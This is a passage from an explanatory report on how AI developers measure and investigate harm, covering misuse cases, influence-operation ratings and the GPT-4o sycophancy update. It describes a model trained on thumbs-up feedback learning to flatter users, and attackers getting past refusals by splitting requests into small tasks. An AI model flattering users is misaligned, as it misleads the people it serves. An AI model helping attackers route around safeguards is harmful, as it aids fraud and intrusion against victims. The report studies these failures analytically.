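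Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They did this even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but they gave lower ratings when they had acted and often regretted it. Developers cannot use satisfaction as a substitute for counting harm, because users may be grateful for a conversation that led them to believe something false.

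Anthropic's and OpenAI's rates can't be used to compare the two products because they measure different things. OpenAI counted users and messages with signs of a mental state, while Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations and depends partly on Claude's replies. Even Anthropic's figure for vulnerability covers isolation, bereavement and financial collapse as well as mental illness.

### What happened to the person afterwards

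None of these counts measures what happened to people after they closed the chat. Two people might send the same message about suicide and get the same careful reply, after which one calls her sister and the other tells no one. The statistics would count both as users with signs of suicidal intent who received a compliant reply. They may also include people who were asking on behalf of a friend or writing a novel.

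If someone stops writing, a developer cannot tell whether that person has recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. A fall in undesired replies is good news, but it does not measure whether suicides or hospital admissions have fallen. A count also cannot show how many people a conversation helped, since someone who felt better usually had no reason to report it.

Trials of well-being follow a few volunteers for weeks, and lawsuits over individual deaths reveal what happened to some users, but neither shows how common these outcomes are among all the users counted. A longer study of consenting users, perhaps linked to their health records, would still include few people in crisis unless it was very large. At OpenAI's weekly rate, a random group of 10,000 users would include only about 15 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To study more of them, the company would have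 to invite users its classifier had flagged, and tell them they had been flagged. Some would refuse, and those in the worst condition might be the least likely to answer.

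## Tracing misuse to the accounts behind it

Classifiers count harmful conversations, but a fraud ring may spread its work over fifty accounts and do most of it outside the chat. Developers employ investigators to find out who such users are and what they have done. The investigators start from a suspicious account and look for connected accounts and activity. In June 2025 OpenAI called this work "an evolving discipline".

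### From a first signal to a ban

An investigation begins with an alert from the developer's own systems or a tip from outside. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one that began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to alter how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic's staff kept investigating because the work was planned for a military institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service.

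Tips come from other companies, researchers and sometimes the abusers themselves. WhatsApp supplied the first lead to a scam network in Cambodia that OpenAI exposed in July 2026, according to the Chinese news report *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (IT之家, 2026). In an earlier case, scammers sending bulk text messages to American phone numbers happened to text an OpenAI investigator.

The investigators then look for other accounts with the same operator. They compare registration details, network addresses, working hours, language and reused text. For example, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent fraudulent messages. Most signs are weaker than that, so investigators need several of them. If the signs are independent, they combine like this:

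*odds that an account belongs to a scammer = starting odds × strength of sign 1 × strength of sign 2 × …*

The strength of a sign is how many times more common it is among scammers than among other users. In an invented example, one in 1,000 accounts that translate love letters belongs to a scammer. Writing to dozens of recipients is 20 times more common among scammers, mentioning an investment platform is 10 times more common, and sharing a payment card with a banned account is 25 times more common. An account with only the first sign has a 2% chance of belonging to a scammer. With all three signs, the odds are 5,000 to 999, which is an 83% chance. About one in six such accounts would still be innocent, and more if the signs tend to occur together for harmless reasons.

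Judging who is behind the accounts is harder than linking them, because technical traces can show that two accounts share an operator but seldom show who pays the operator. OpenAI found that the language, time zones and interests of one group fitted what security experts know about North Korean hackers, but said it could not confirm this independently. In a Chinese surveillance case, Anthropic had high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor working for government clients.

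The developer then bans the accounts, and may warn victims, other companies and the authorities. Anthropic contacted all three after banning a group of data thieves. Anthropic also uses what it learns to change its safeguards. For example, it has added classifiers for explosives and weapons development, and is training later models using cases in which Claude first refused and then complied.

A ban does not always stop the activity. The operator of the platform for life scientists regained access within days. A consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service lost his account, but the system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it. The number of banned accounts is therefore a better measure of how much work a company has done than of how much harm it has prevented.

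### The gray zone

Many requests from abusers look like anyone else's. Requests to translate a text, modify code or create a website fall into what OpenAI calls a "gray zone", because they could indicate either innocent activity or abuse, depending on the context. When ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests, the developer asked for pieces of code that also have legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behavior rather than judging single exchanges.

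Anthropic had the same difficulty with a procurement manager in Moscow, who asked Claude for supplier lists, price inquiries and tender documents. Each request was mundane, but together they were part of a plan to get around European export controls. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying tools. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small tasks across separate sessions.

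In another of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles were AI personas running on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a single exchange showed that the customer believed the persona was a real person.

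In biology, even an account's full history may not show whether the user intends harm. Two of Anthropic's cases concerned scientists who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that can lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so by design it let most of this work through. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and it banned them for using Claude from unsupported countries. It concludes that a classifier cannot detect intent in such work, and that developers should offer their strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked. These checks would help against outsiders who hide their identity, but less against a state laboratory with respectable credentials that conceals its purpose.

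### What Anthropic found in 2026

The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Its investigators have no control group, so they have to estimate uplift by judgment.

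In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacker with political motives attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and the firms that supply their software. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacker had gained internal access to at least 14 of them. The stolen databases, an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes in total, included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and the application records of students, some of them minors. The hacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, and these included people's political opinions. The hacker also combined the new material with older leaks in a search service with tens of millions of entries, where anyone could search by name for people connected to the targeted movement.

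The second case concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. In one break-in, they began bulk theft within hours of first access, and in another they went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. The group also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

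Estimating uplift requires comparing what the attackers did with AI, which these figures measure, with what they could have done without it. The three-hour break-in was 24 times as fast with AI if a comparable crew without it would have needed three days, but only twice as fast if that crew would have needed six hours. Anthropic writes that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, but it offers no comparable case without AI. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, so the group might have carried out some of these without a model. The hacktivist's case is better evidence of uplift, because it is hard to see how one person could have broken into 14 organizations and built the search service so quickly without help.

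Investigators seldom see how an operation ends, but users sometimes reveal the outcome when they return to the model. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. Within hours, the group asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong, so Anthropic infers that the test failed.

The misuse in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. It says the safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, and one of its cases supports this. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. But there were also fewer opportunities to misuse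 Fable and Mythos, because Fable was available for only part of the period and Mythos is not open to the general public. The finding also covers only misuse that the investigators could detect.

### The 832 accounts

Three months earlier, Anthropic had published a statistical study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) summarizes the study, and *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains the method. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used AI to write malware, and 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to another inside a network they had already entered.

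The 832 accounts are a non-random subset of those Anthropic banned for such activity. Anthropic chose accounts it knew enough about to match the user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. A user banned after two requests would probably have left too little to match, so the sample is likely to lean toward persistent users. The 67.3% therefore applies to this sample, not to cyber misuse of Claude in general.

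Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. If they had multiplied the parts, as in the product *N × p × q × s × c*, a user who has written working malware but has no known victim would score zero. Adding them gives that user a score above zero. But the sum doesn't measure the amount of harm, so an account with 60 points is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one with 30. Guru and colleagues say the scores rate how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

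The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The choice of accounts could also have contributed. Suppose that in each half-year Anthropic bans 500 riskier users and 1,000 less risky ones. In the first half, it has enough detail to include a fifth of each group, so the sample contains 100 riskier users and 200 others, and the riskier share is 33%. In the second half, its investigators get better at reconstructing serious attacks, so it can include half of the riskier users but still only a fifth of the others. The sample then contains 250 riskier users and 200 others, and the riskier share is 56%, although the users have not changed.

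There are signs that some of the change was real. Attackers used AI 8.9% more to find accounts inside a network they had entered, and 8.6% less for phishing, the fraudulent messages that start many attacks. This fits the riskier operations in the September report, but the same selection could affect these figures too.

Guru and colleagues also write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. Their figures for this are shares of a chosen sample, which can rise even while the number of attackers falls. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), an automatically written entry in an incident database, goes further and describes the study as revealing "a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks". To show a surge, Anthropic would have to publish the total number of accounts used for cyber operations in each period, along with how many users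 it had and how much effort it put into finding those accounts.

The study also found that the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does the technical work for people who could not do it themselves. That is plausible, but every attacker in the study used AI, so the study cannot show that the difference used to be larger.

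### Whether attackers can do more than before

In October 2025 OpenAI gave a much less alarming account. Scripps News' *‘Evolution, not revolution’* quotes OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo, who said that criminals and propagandists were using "new tools to do the same old job". He said OpenAI had called this evolution, not revolution, a year earlier and still thought so. His colleague Michael Flossman said that in every case OpenAI disrupted, it saw small gains in efficiency and no new capabilities.

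OpenAI's scam cases fit this description. It traced networks to Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that used ChatGPT mostly to translate, write messages and create content for websites and social media. OpenAI divides these scams into three stages: the ping (a first contact), the zing (a message meant to excite or frighten the victim) and the sting (the demand for money). Fraudsters worked this way long before chatbots. OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to commit them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more harm than it enables, because one scammer can send a single generated message to thousands of people.

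OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more automated operation, which OpenAI named Date Bait. Scammers very likely based in Cambodia advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist chatted with the men who replied, and then people using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers' own messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and some of the messages were progress reports on the victims, in which scam workers may have exaggerated to their bosses.

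In a second case, False Witness, scammers posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that people had lost to other fraudsters. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms issued public warnings, which independently confirm that the scam existed but not how much ChatGPT contributed to it. OpenAI thinks that how scammers reach their targets, such as through ads aimed at a particular group, matters a great deal to their success regardless of how much AI they use. If so, the model's own share of the harm, *c*, may be fairly small for many scams.

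In the newest Cambodian case, scammers in the border town of Poipet used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and impersonating the police, and OpenAI banned their accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The total loss is unknown, but IT之家 reports that some scammers mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars.

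CNA's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes an investigation by journalists that reached a stronger conclusion than OpenAI's, finding that American technology is powering a "revolution" in the scam industry. The two conclusions don't directly contradict each other, because the technology in the investigation includes Starlink's satellite internet as well as chatbots.

Anthropic's 2026 findings are closer to OpenAI's than they first appear. Anthropic also writes that the attacks were familiar and that none depended on an entirely new technique. It thinks attacks have become cheaper because models now do the labor that used to set well-funded groups apart. The companies differ mainly over what counts as a new ability. OpenAI asked whether its models gave attackers anything they could not have obtained from public sources, while Anthropic asked whether one person can now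 do what used to take a team. A lone hacktivist with the output of ten people has no ability that is new to the world, but he can do things to his victims that he could not do before.

The difference in cost can be large, as it was for the dating apps. Their personas handled about 169,000 messages a day. At one reply a minute for eight hours, the studio would have needed about 350 writers every day. An older kind of chatbot would also have cost little, but it would probably have fooled fewer customers.

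The companies also saw different uses of their models. In one of its malware cases, OpenAI noted that its models had not run any of the attacker's tools. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic describes, Claude carried out or directed parts of the attack, and 80% of the accounts in the June study had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The eleven months between the reports also matter because OpenAI made its judgment long before it rated one of its own models Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's view of influence operations seems to have changed less. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that in October 2026 the company still described AI as working alongside more traditional tactics.

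Other companies' reports support parts of this picture. Anthropic cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on a method that Russian spies used against hotel guests, and a Google report on attempts to copy models through distillation. Microsoft's report confirms that attackers used the method, but that doesn't show how much faster AI made them. On present evidence, AI lets attackers do familiar things faster, in more places and with fewer people. This probably makes a real difference to what individuals and small groups can do, but nobody has measured how large it is.

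### Cases nobody sees

Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. OpenAI's figure of more than 40 networks by October 2025 is not a full count. Such cases can prove that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is or whether it is becoming more common.

Anthropic came closer to a count in biology, where its staff searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial. They found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Reading only the five published case studies would give a more alarming impression.

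Developers could estimate how many abusers they miss by comparing two independent sources. Suppose a developer's classifiers find 60 fraud rings, a messaging company separately finds 40 that use the same model, and 20 are on both lists. The classifiers have then caught half of the messaging company's rings. If they catch half of all rings, there are about 120 in total:

*estimated total = 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120*

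The estimate will be too low if the two companies exchange tips, because their lists will then overlap more than they would by chance, or if both miss careful rings. Attackers who use stolen access are especially hard to count. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month through other customers' API keys, the codes that identify a paying user's software, so the activity appeared under those customers' names.

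Some users go elsewhere when a model refuses. The platform for life scientists began sending biology questions to more permissive models, and its developer wrote a test that failed if a sensitive question reached Claude. Anthropic would have recorded fewer dangerous requests, even though the scientists were still making them. In a case from OpenAI, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit reports which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead despite the refusal.

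### Checking the companies' accounts

Outsiders cannot read the conversations behind these reports, so they have to trust the company's selection and interpretation of them. Steven Adler's warning about selective publication applies here too. The conflict of interest is clearest in the section on distillation, where Anthropic accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying Claude. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, and outsiders cannot check that number against the logs. But Anthropic also reports failures that a purely promotional document would have left out, including safeguards that were bypassed on a second attempt and the banned operator who returned within days.

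Outsiders can check some claims without the logs. Anthropic lists web domains, network addresses and app names that other investigators can look up. After OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had promoted a think tank, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers said the think tank had falsely listed them as affiliates. Their statements are evidence that the think tank was deceptive, but they don't show who ran it or what ChatGPT wrote for it.

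The companies have reasons for leaving details out. Anthropic withholds the countries, the institutions and most of the organisms and techniques in its biology cases because, it says, the people involved are working scientists whom it does not accuse of intending harm and whom publicity could endanger. It told Apple and Google how the dating apps had deceived their reviewers but did not publish the details. Guru and colleagues anonymized the 832 accounts so that nobody could identify the users. A full description of a successful attack could also help other attackers. As a result, outsiders can check a claim about a fraudulent dating app far more easily than a claim that somebody used a model for dangerous virus research.

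## Rating the reach of influence operations

Outsiders can check influence operations more easily than most misuse, because propaganda usually has to be public to have any effect. Before 2022, OpenAI had prepared for these operations more than for any other kind of misuse. Once OpenAI's investigators have linked accounts to an operation, they look for the operation's posts on other platforms and rate how far its messages spread beyond its own accounts.

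### Six categories of spread

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, devised the rating system in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), before he joined the company. In his system, the insertion point is the place where operators first post a message, such as a group of like-minded users on X. A breakout happens when people outside the operation carry the message into a new community. An operation's category depends on how far the message spreads through breakouts.

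| Category | Evidence required | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish campaign on Twitter against political protesters |
| 2 | It reaches new communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without breaking out | A pro-Chinese spam network whose only reactions came from its own accounts |
| 3 | It reaches new communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
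| 4 | Mainstream media report it | A false story about Qatar's World Cup, briefly carried by Reuters |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it | An actor's post linking 5G phone networks to COVID-19 |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which senior officials resigned |

An operation's category can fall as well as rise, because it describes the operation at one moment. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, reached Category Six in 2016, but by October 2019 it had only limited spread on one platform. Hostile coverage also counts as a breakout, because an article that debunks a message shows it to new readers.

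A count of the posts OpenAI's models write would measure the operators' output rather than their audience, though it would be easier to produce. A model can also write extra posts with almost no effort. Volume was a poor guide to reach even before chatbots. The Polish campaign produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, but its volume was back to zero within a couple of hours. In the product *N × p × q × s × c*, a count of generated posts covers only *N* and *p*, while evidence of spread bears on *q*, since propaganda cannot change the mind of someone who never sees it.

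View totals have other faults. News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen the Internet Research Agency's posts. Nimmo objects that this figure left out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, and did not account for fake accounts that inflated the traffic or for how often each person saw the posts.

### The Stop News correction

Evidence of a breakout can be fake. In 2024 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently run by a Russian marketing company, that wrote articles for websites posing as news outlets in Africa and the UK. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024), the operation attracted little attention on social media. Most of its accounts on X had fewer than 100 followers, and those that Meta found on Facebook and Instagram had 2,100 in total. But announcements of "information partnerships" with the fake outlets appeared on the websites of a Welsh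 school, a Yorkshire church and a Californian business association. Because real organizations seemed to have partnered with the operation, OpenAI placed it in Category Three, but noted that it did not know how the partnerships came about.

A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Category Two. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers had found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the organizations' websites to add the announcements without the administrators' knowledge.

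By then the operation was also making short videos with an AI-generated newsreader. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The newsreader's YouTube and TikTok channels had about 1,900 followers each. The 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views, an average of 5,100. On TikTok, the most popular video had 63,300 views and the least popular had 87. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them.

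Stop News's rating fell between the two reports because OpenAI no longer had evidence that real communities had taken up its messages, although view counts alone might suggest that it had become more successful. The mistake was possible because the higher rating depended largely on one kind of evidence. An email to the school in Wales might have disproved that evidence in 2024. Because the evidence was public, researchers without access to OpenAI's logs could find the error. They could not check the company's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis in the same way.

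Follower counts can mislead in the same way. In another operation, OpenAI found an X account with 17,000 followers that somebody had opened in 2014, used for three days and then left silent until mid-2024. This pattern is typical of accounts that operators have taken over, so many of the followers may have followed it for unrelated reasons. OpenAI put the public part of the operation at the low end of Category Two.

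### Ratings from 2024 to 2026

The table shows the ratings for some of the operations that OpenAI has exposed.

| Operation | Published | Category | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five operations | May 2024 | 2 or lower | No breakout to real communities |
| Four networks with some election content | October 2024 | 2 | No viral posts or lasting audiences |
| Hoax about a Russian "troll" | October 2024 | Upper 3 | Thousands of retweets, spread to other platforms, press inquiries |
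| Stop News | October 2024, revised 2025 | 3, then 2 | Partnerships that were probably fictional |
| Tech and Tariffs | June 2026 | 1 | One platform, little or no engagement |
| Data Center Bandwagon | June 2026 | 2 | Several platforms, no meaningful breakout |
| International Burke Institute | August 2026 | Lower 3 | Some signs of real audiences, including on Telegram |
| Bogus Bylines | October 2026 | 4 | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
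| Dark Clark | October 2026 | 5 | Fact-checks and official denials |

In 2024, a hoax about AI spread the most widely. Someone, probably in the United States, posted what looked like an error message from a Russian propagandist whose ChatGPT credits had run out. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) explains that its models could not have produced the message. The original post had five reposts and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further.

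The two campaigns of June 2026 probably came from China. One claimed that data centers were raising Americans' electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) puts the tariff campaign in Category One. The security news site CyberScoop reported that the two were rated 1 and 2, so the data-center campaign, which posted on several platforms, was in Category Two. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI is not neutral, since it has been raising money to build data centers. The low rating makes bias less of a worry, because a company that wanted to blame foreign propaganda for opposition to data centers would have had reason to exaggerate the campaign's reach.

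Researchers accused the International Burke Institute, a think tank, of falsely listing them as affiliates. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. The operation's social media posts typically had few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. These follower counts are weak support for Category Three because operators can buy followers. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that UNICEF denied being a partner of the institute, so this operation, like Stop News, seems to have invented a partnership.

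The highest ratings in the table came two months later, for two operations that OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) named Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. The company rated them 5 and 4, respectively, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). Dark Clark was a Russian operation that aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a research organization called the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for.

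The operation's fakes drew public responses. In March 2026, fact-checkers at Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee saying the government was about to cut off the water supply to La Paz, and the Bolivian government issued a denial.

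Nimmo's paper places an operation in Category Five when prominent people amplify its message. An official's denial fits this definition if repeating a claim in order to reject it counts as amplifying it. A stricter rater might have chosen Category Four, and a looser one might have treated the denial as a concrete government response and chosen Six. Nimmo also wrote OpenAI's June 2026 report. His involvement helps keep the company's ratings consistent with his intentions, but it doesn't show whether independent raters would agree. To find out, researchers could give several analysts the same evidence and compare their ratings.

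### What carried the messages further

The amount of AI-generated text does not explain these differences. In February 2026 OpenAI described how accounts linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar generated social media posts in batches. Some posts had tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch had almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that published the posts was probably a main cause.

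This comparison is informative because the posts came from the same model and the same operators at about the same time. But the operators may have saved their best posts for their most popular accounts. Assigning posts to accounts at random would separate the effect of the post from the effect of the account, though doing this with real propaganda would be irresponsible.

Operators without a popular account can reach the audience of an established publication by getting articles published there. In Bogus Bylines, Iranian operators used seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the war between the United States and Iran. Most of the outlets that accepted the articles were small or medium-sized, but Antoniuk reports that one had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook. That figure is an upper limit on one outlet's Facebook audience and a poor guide to how many people read the articles,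 which often got few comments or reactions. The operation's own social media comments also drew little response.

The method predates this case. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that a Chinese actor had placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American news outlets. Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* describes a Russian campaign that used ChatGPT to write analysis under the name of an invented expert, Dr Manuel Godsin. One of South Africa's largest media companies published the analysis, and other African outlets and MSN also carried it. The research group Code for Africa independently verified the Russian campaign.

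An editor who accepts a planted article gives the operation an audience and some credibility. Editors can therefore also stop it by calling an unknown contributor or checking that the person exists.

### How much of the reach belongs to the model

The model's share, *c*, is hard to estimate because operators combine the model with accounts, websites, advertisements and employees. OpenAI wrote that the October 2026 operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Much of the Social Research Center's material was original research by its staff. ChatGPT helped with the fake leaked documents and the scripts for audio recordings, but a competent propagandist could write a one-minute script in an hour without it.

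The model made a larger difference to A2Z, one of the election-related networks of 2024. A2Z ran about 150 accounts on X and Facebook, posted in 11 languages and mainly praised the government of Azerbaijan. OpenAI thinks an operation of this size would once have needed a large team. After OpenAI banned the operators in June 2024, the accounts it had identified stopped posting and had not resumed by late August. This is unusually direct evidence that an operation's output depended on a model. Yet posts with A2Z's stylized images typically got no more than five reactions, and OpenAI rated the network Category Two.

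The model contributed more to A2Z than to Dark Clark, and A2Z had the smaller reach. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and operators who combine A2Z's automation with Dark Clark's access to real institutions might reach more people than either did. But a developer that judged influence operations by the amount of text they generated would probably have worried more about A2Z.

### Spread is not persuasion

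Nimmo did not design the scale to measure changes of opinion, which he considers impractical to measure while an operation is under way. He writes that wider spread "does not necessarily equate to actual impact". For example, a politician may repeat a false claim in a debate and find that nobody believes it. A fact-check raises the operation's rating, but it may also turn readers against the people who spread the claim.

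An operation can be rated Category Six, the highest category, even if it achieved little. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organized two opposing rallies in Houston and told people attending one of them to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo gives the event the top rating because an investigator who discovered the plan beforehand would have had to treat it as urgent. That makes sense for a warning, but it would be misleading to count every Category Six operation as a success.

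The scale can also underrate operations that do not seek a large audience. An operator who spends a year befriending 20 parliamentary aides may influence a law without any public post spreading. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works better for campaigns that seek virality than for those that build relationships. Anthropic made a similar point in April 2025, after finding a business that used Claude to run political personas for its clients. The objection is sound, and OpenAI has partly conceded it in practice. For the X account with 17,000 followers, the company rated only the public posts because it lacked the evidence to assess the operators' covert approaches to people.

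Operators' reports to their bosses and clients can reveal an operation's goals, which outsiders usually have to guess, but they are poor evidence of its success because employees want to keep their jobs and contractors want to keep their clients. The people behind Dark Clark used ChatGPT to update their bosses, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. Both Stop News and Bogus Bylines looked like the work of companies for hire. A fake partnership with a British school could impress a paying client as well as a reader.

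### What evidence of changed opinion would require

The traditional method is to poll the target audience before, during and after a campaign. Investigators rarely have the first poll, because they usually discover an operation after it has begun. They could study comments on social media instead, but most people who see a post never comment on it.

Even with good timing, a national poll would miss most effects. Suppose that 2% of a country's adults hear a fake recording, and that the share of them who support Ukraine falls by 5 percentage points. National support then falls by only 0.1 point. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is about evenly divided,

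*people needed in each poll ≈ 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ change²*

where 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a change of 0.001, each poll would need about 3.9 million people.

Comparing people who heard the recording with people who did not would be more practical, because the expected difference is 5 points. About 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect that difference, but researchers would have to survey nearly 80,000 people at random to find that many who had heard the recording. The recording still might not be the cause of any difference, because people who follow anti-Ukrainian channels are more likely to hear it, and many of them already opposed Ukraine.

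Random assignment would solve this problem. Researchers could play the recording to some volunteers and a neutral one to others, ask both groups about Ukraine immediately and again a month later, and then tell everyone the truth. A third group could hear a fake that a person wrote without AI, which would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of propaganda. But volunteers listen more attentively than people scrolling through their phones, so the experiment might overstate the effect.

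To estimate the real effect from the experiment, researchers would also need the platforms' records of how many different people heard the recording. If 200,000 people had heard it and the experiment found a lasting 5-point fall in support, the estimated net loss would be 10,000 supporters. The estimate would be lower if many of those people later heard the government's denial and believed it.

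## Cases where internal checks missed or did not prevent harm

In four cases from 2025 and 2026, the harm was plain or the company admitted a mistake, so it is possible to ask where the checks failed. The cases concern an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, a school shooting in Canada, the suicide of a 16-year-old, and sexualized images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Harm from propaganda is harder to establish, since investigators can seldom tell whether it changed anyone's mind. The four cases cannot show how often checks fail, because a check that works seldom leads to a lawsuit or a news story.

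### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked a new model before release. Staff scored the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced testers talked with it to see how it felt to use. Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users but also included questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users.

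The model scored well, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and was studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before release. Staff therefore had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because of a few testers' impressions. They released it, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

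A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Users tend to like flattery, so a flattering model gets better ratings, and testing it on more people only measures their approval more precisely. Sharma and colleagues later found the same problem at Anthropic, where conversations that might distort users' judgment got more thumbs-up than average.

OpenAI had also used such ratings to train the model. During this stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model learns to write more answers like those with high scores. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer wins:

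*honest: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77*

*flattering: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63*

If the weight of user feedback changes to 40% and both signals stay the same, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so the model learns to flatter.

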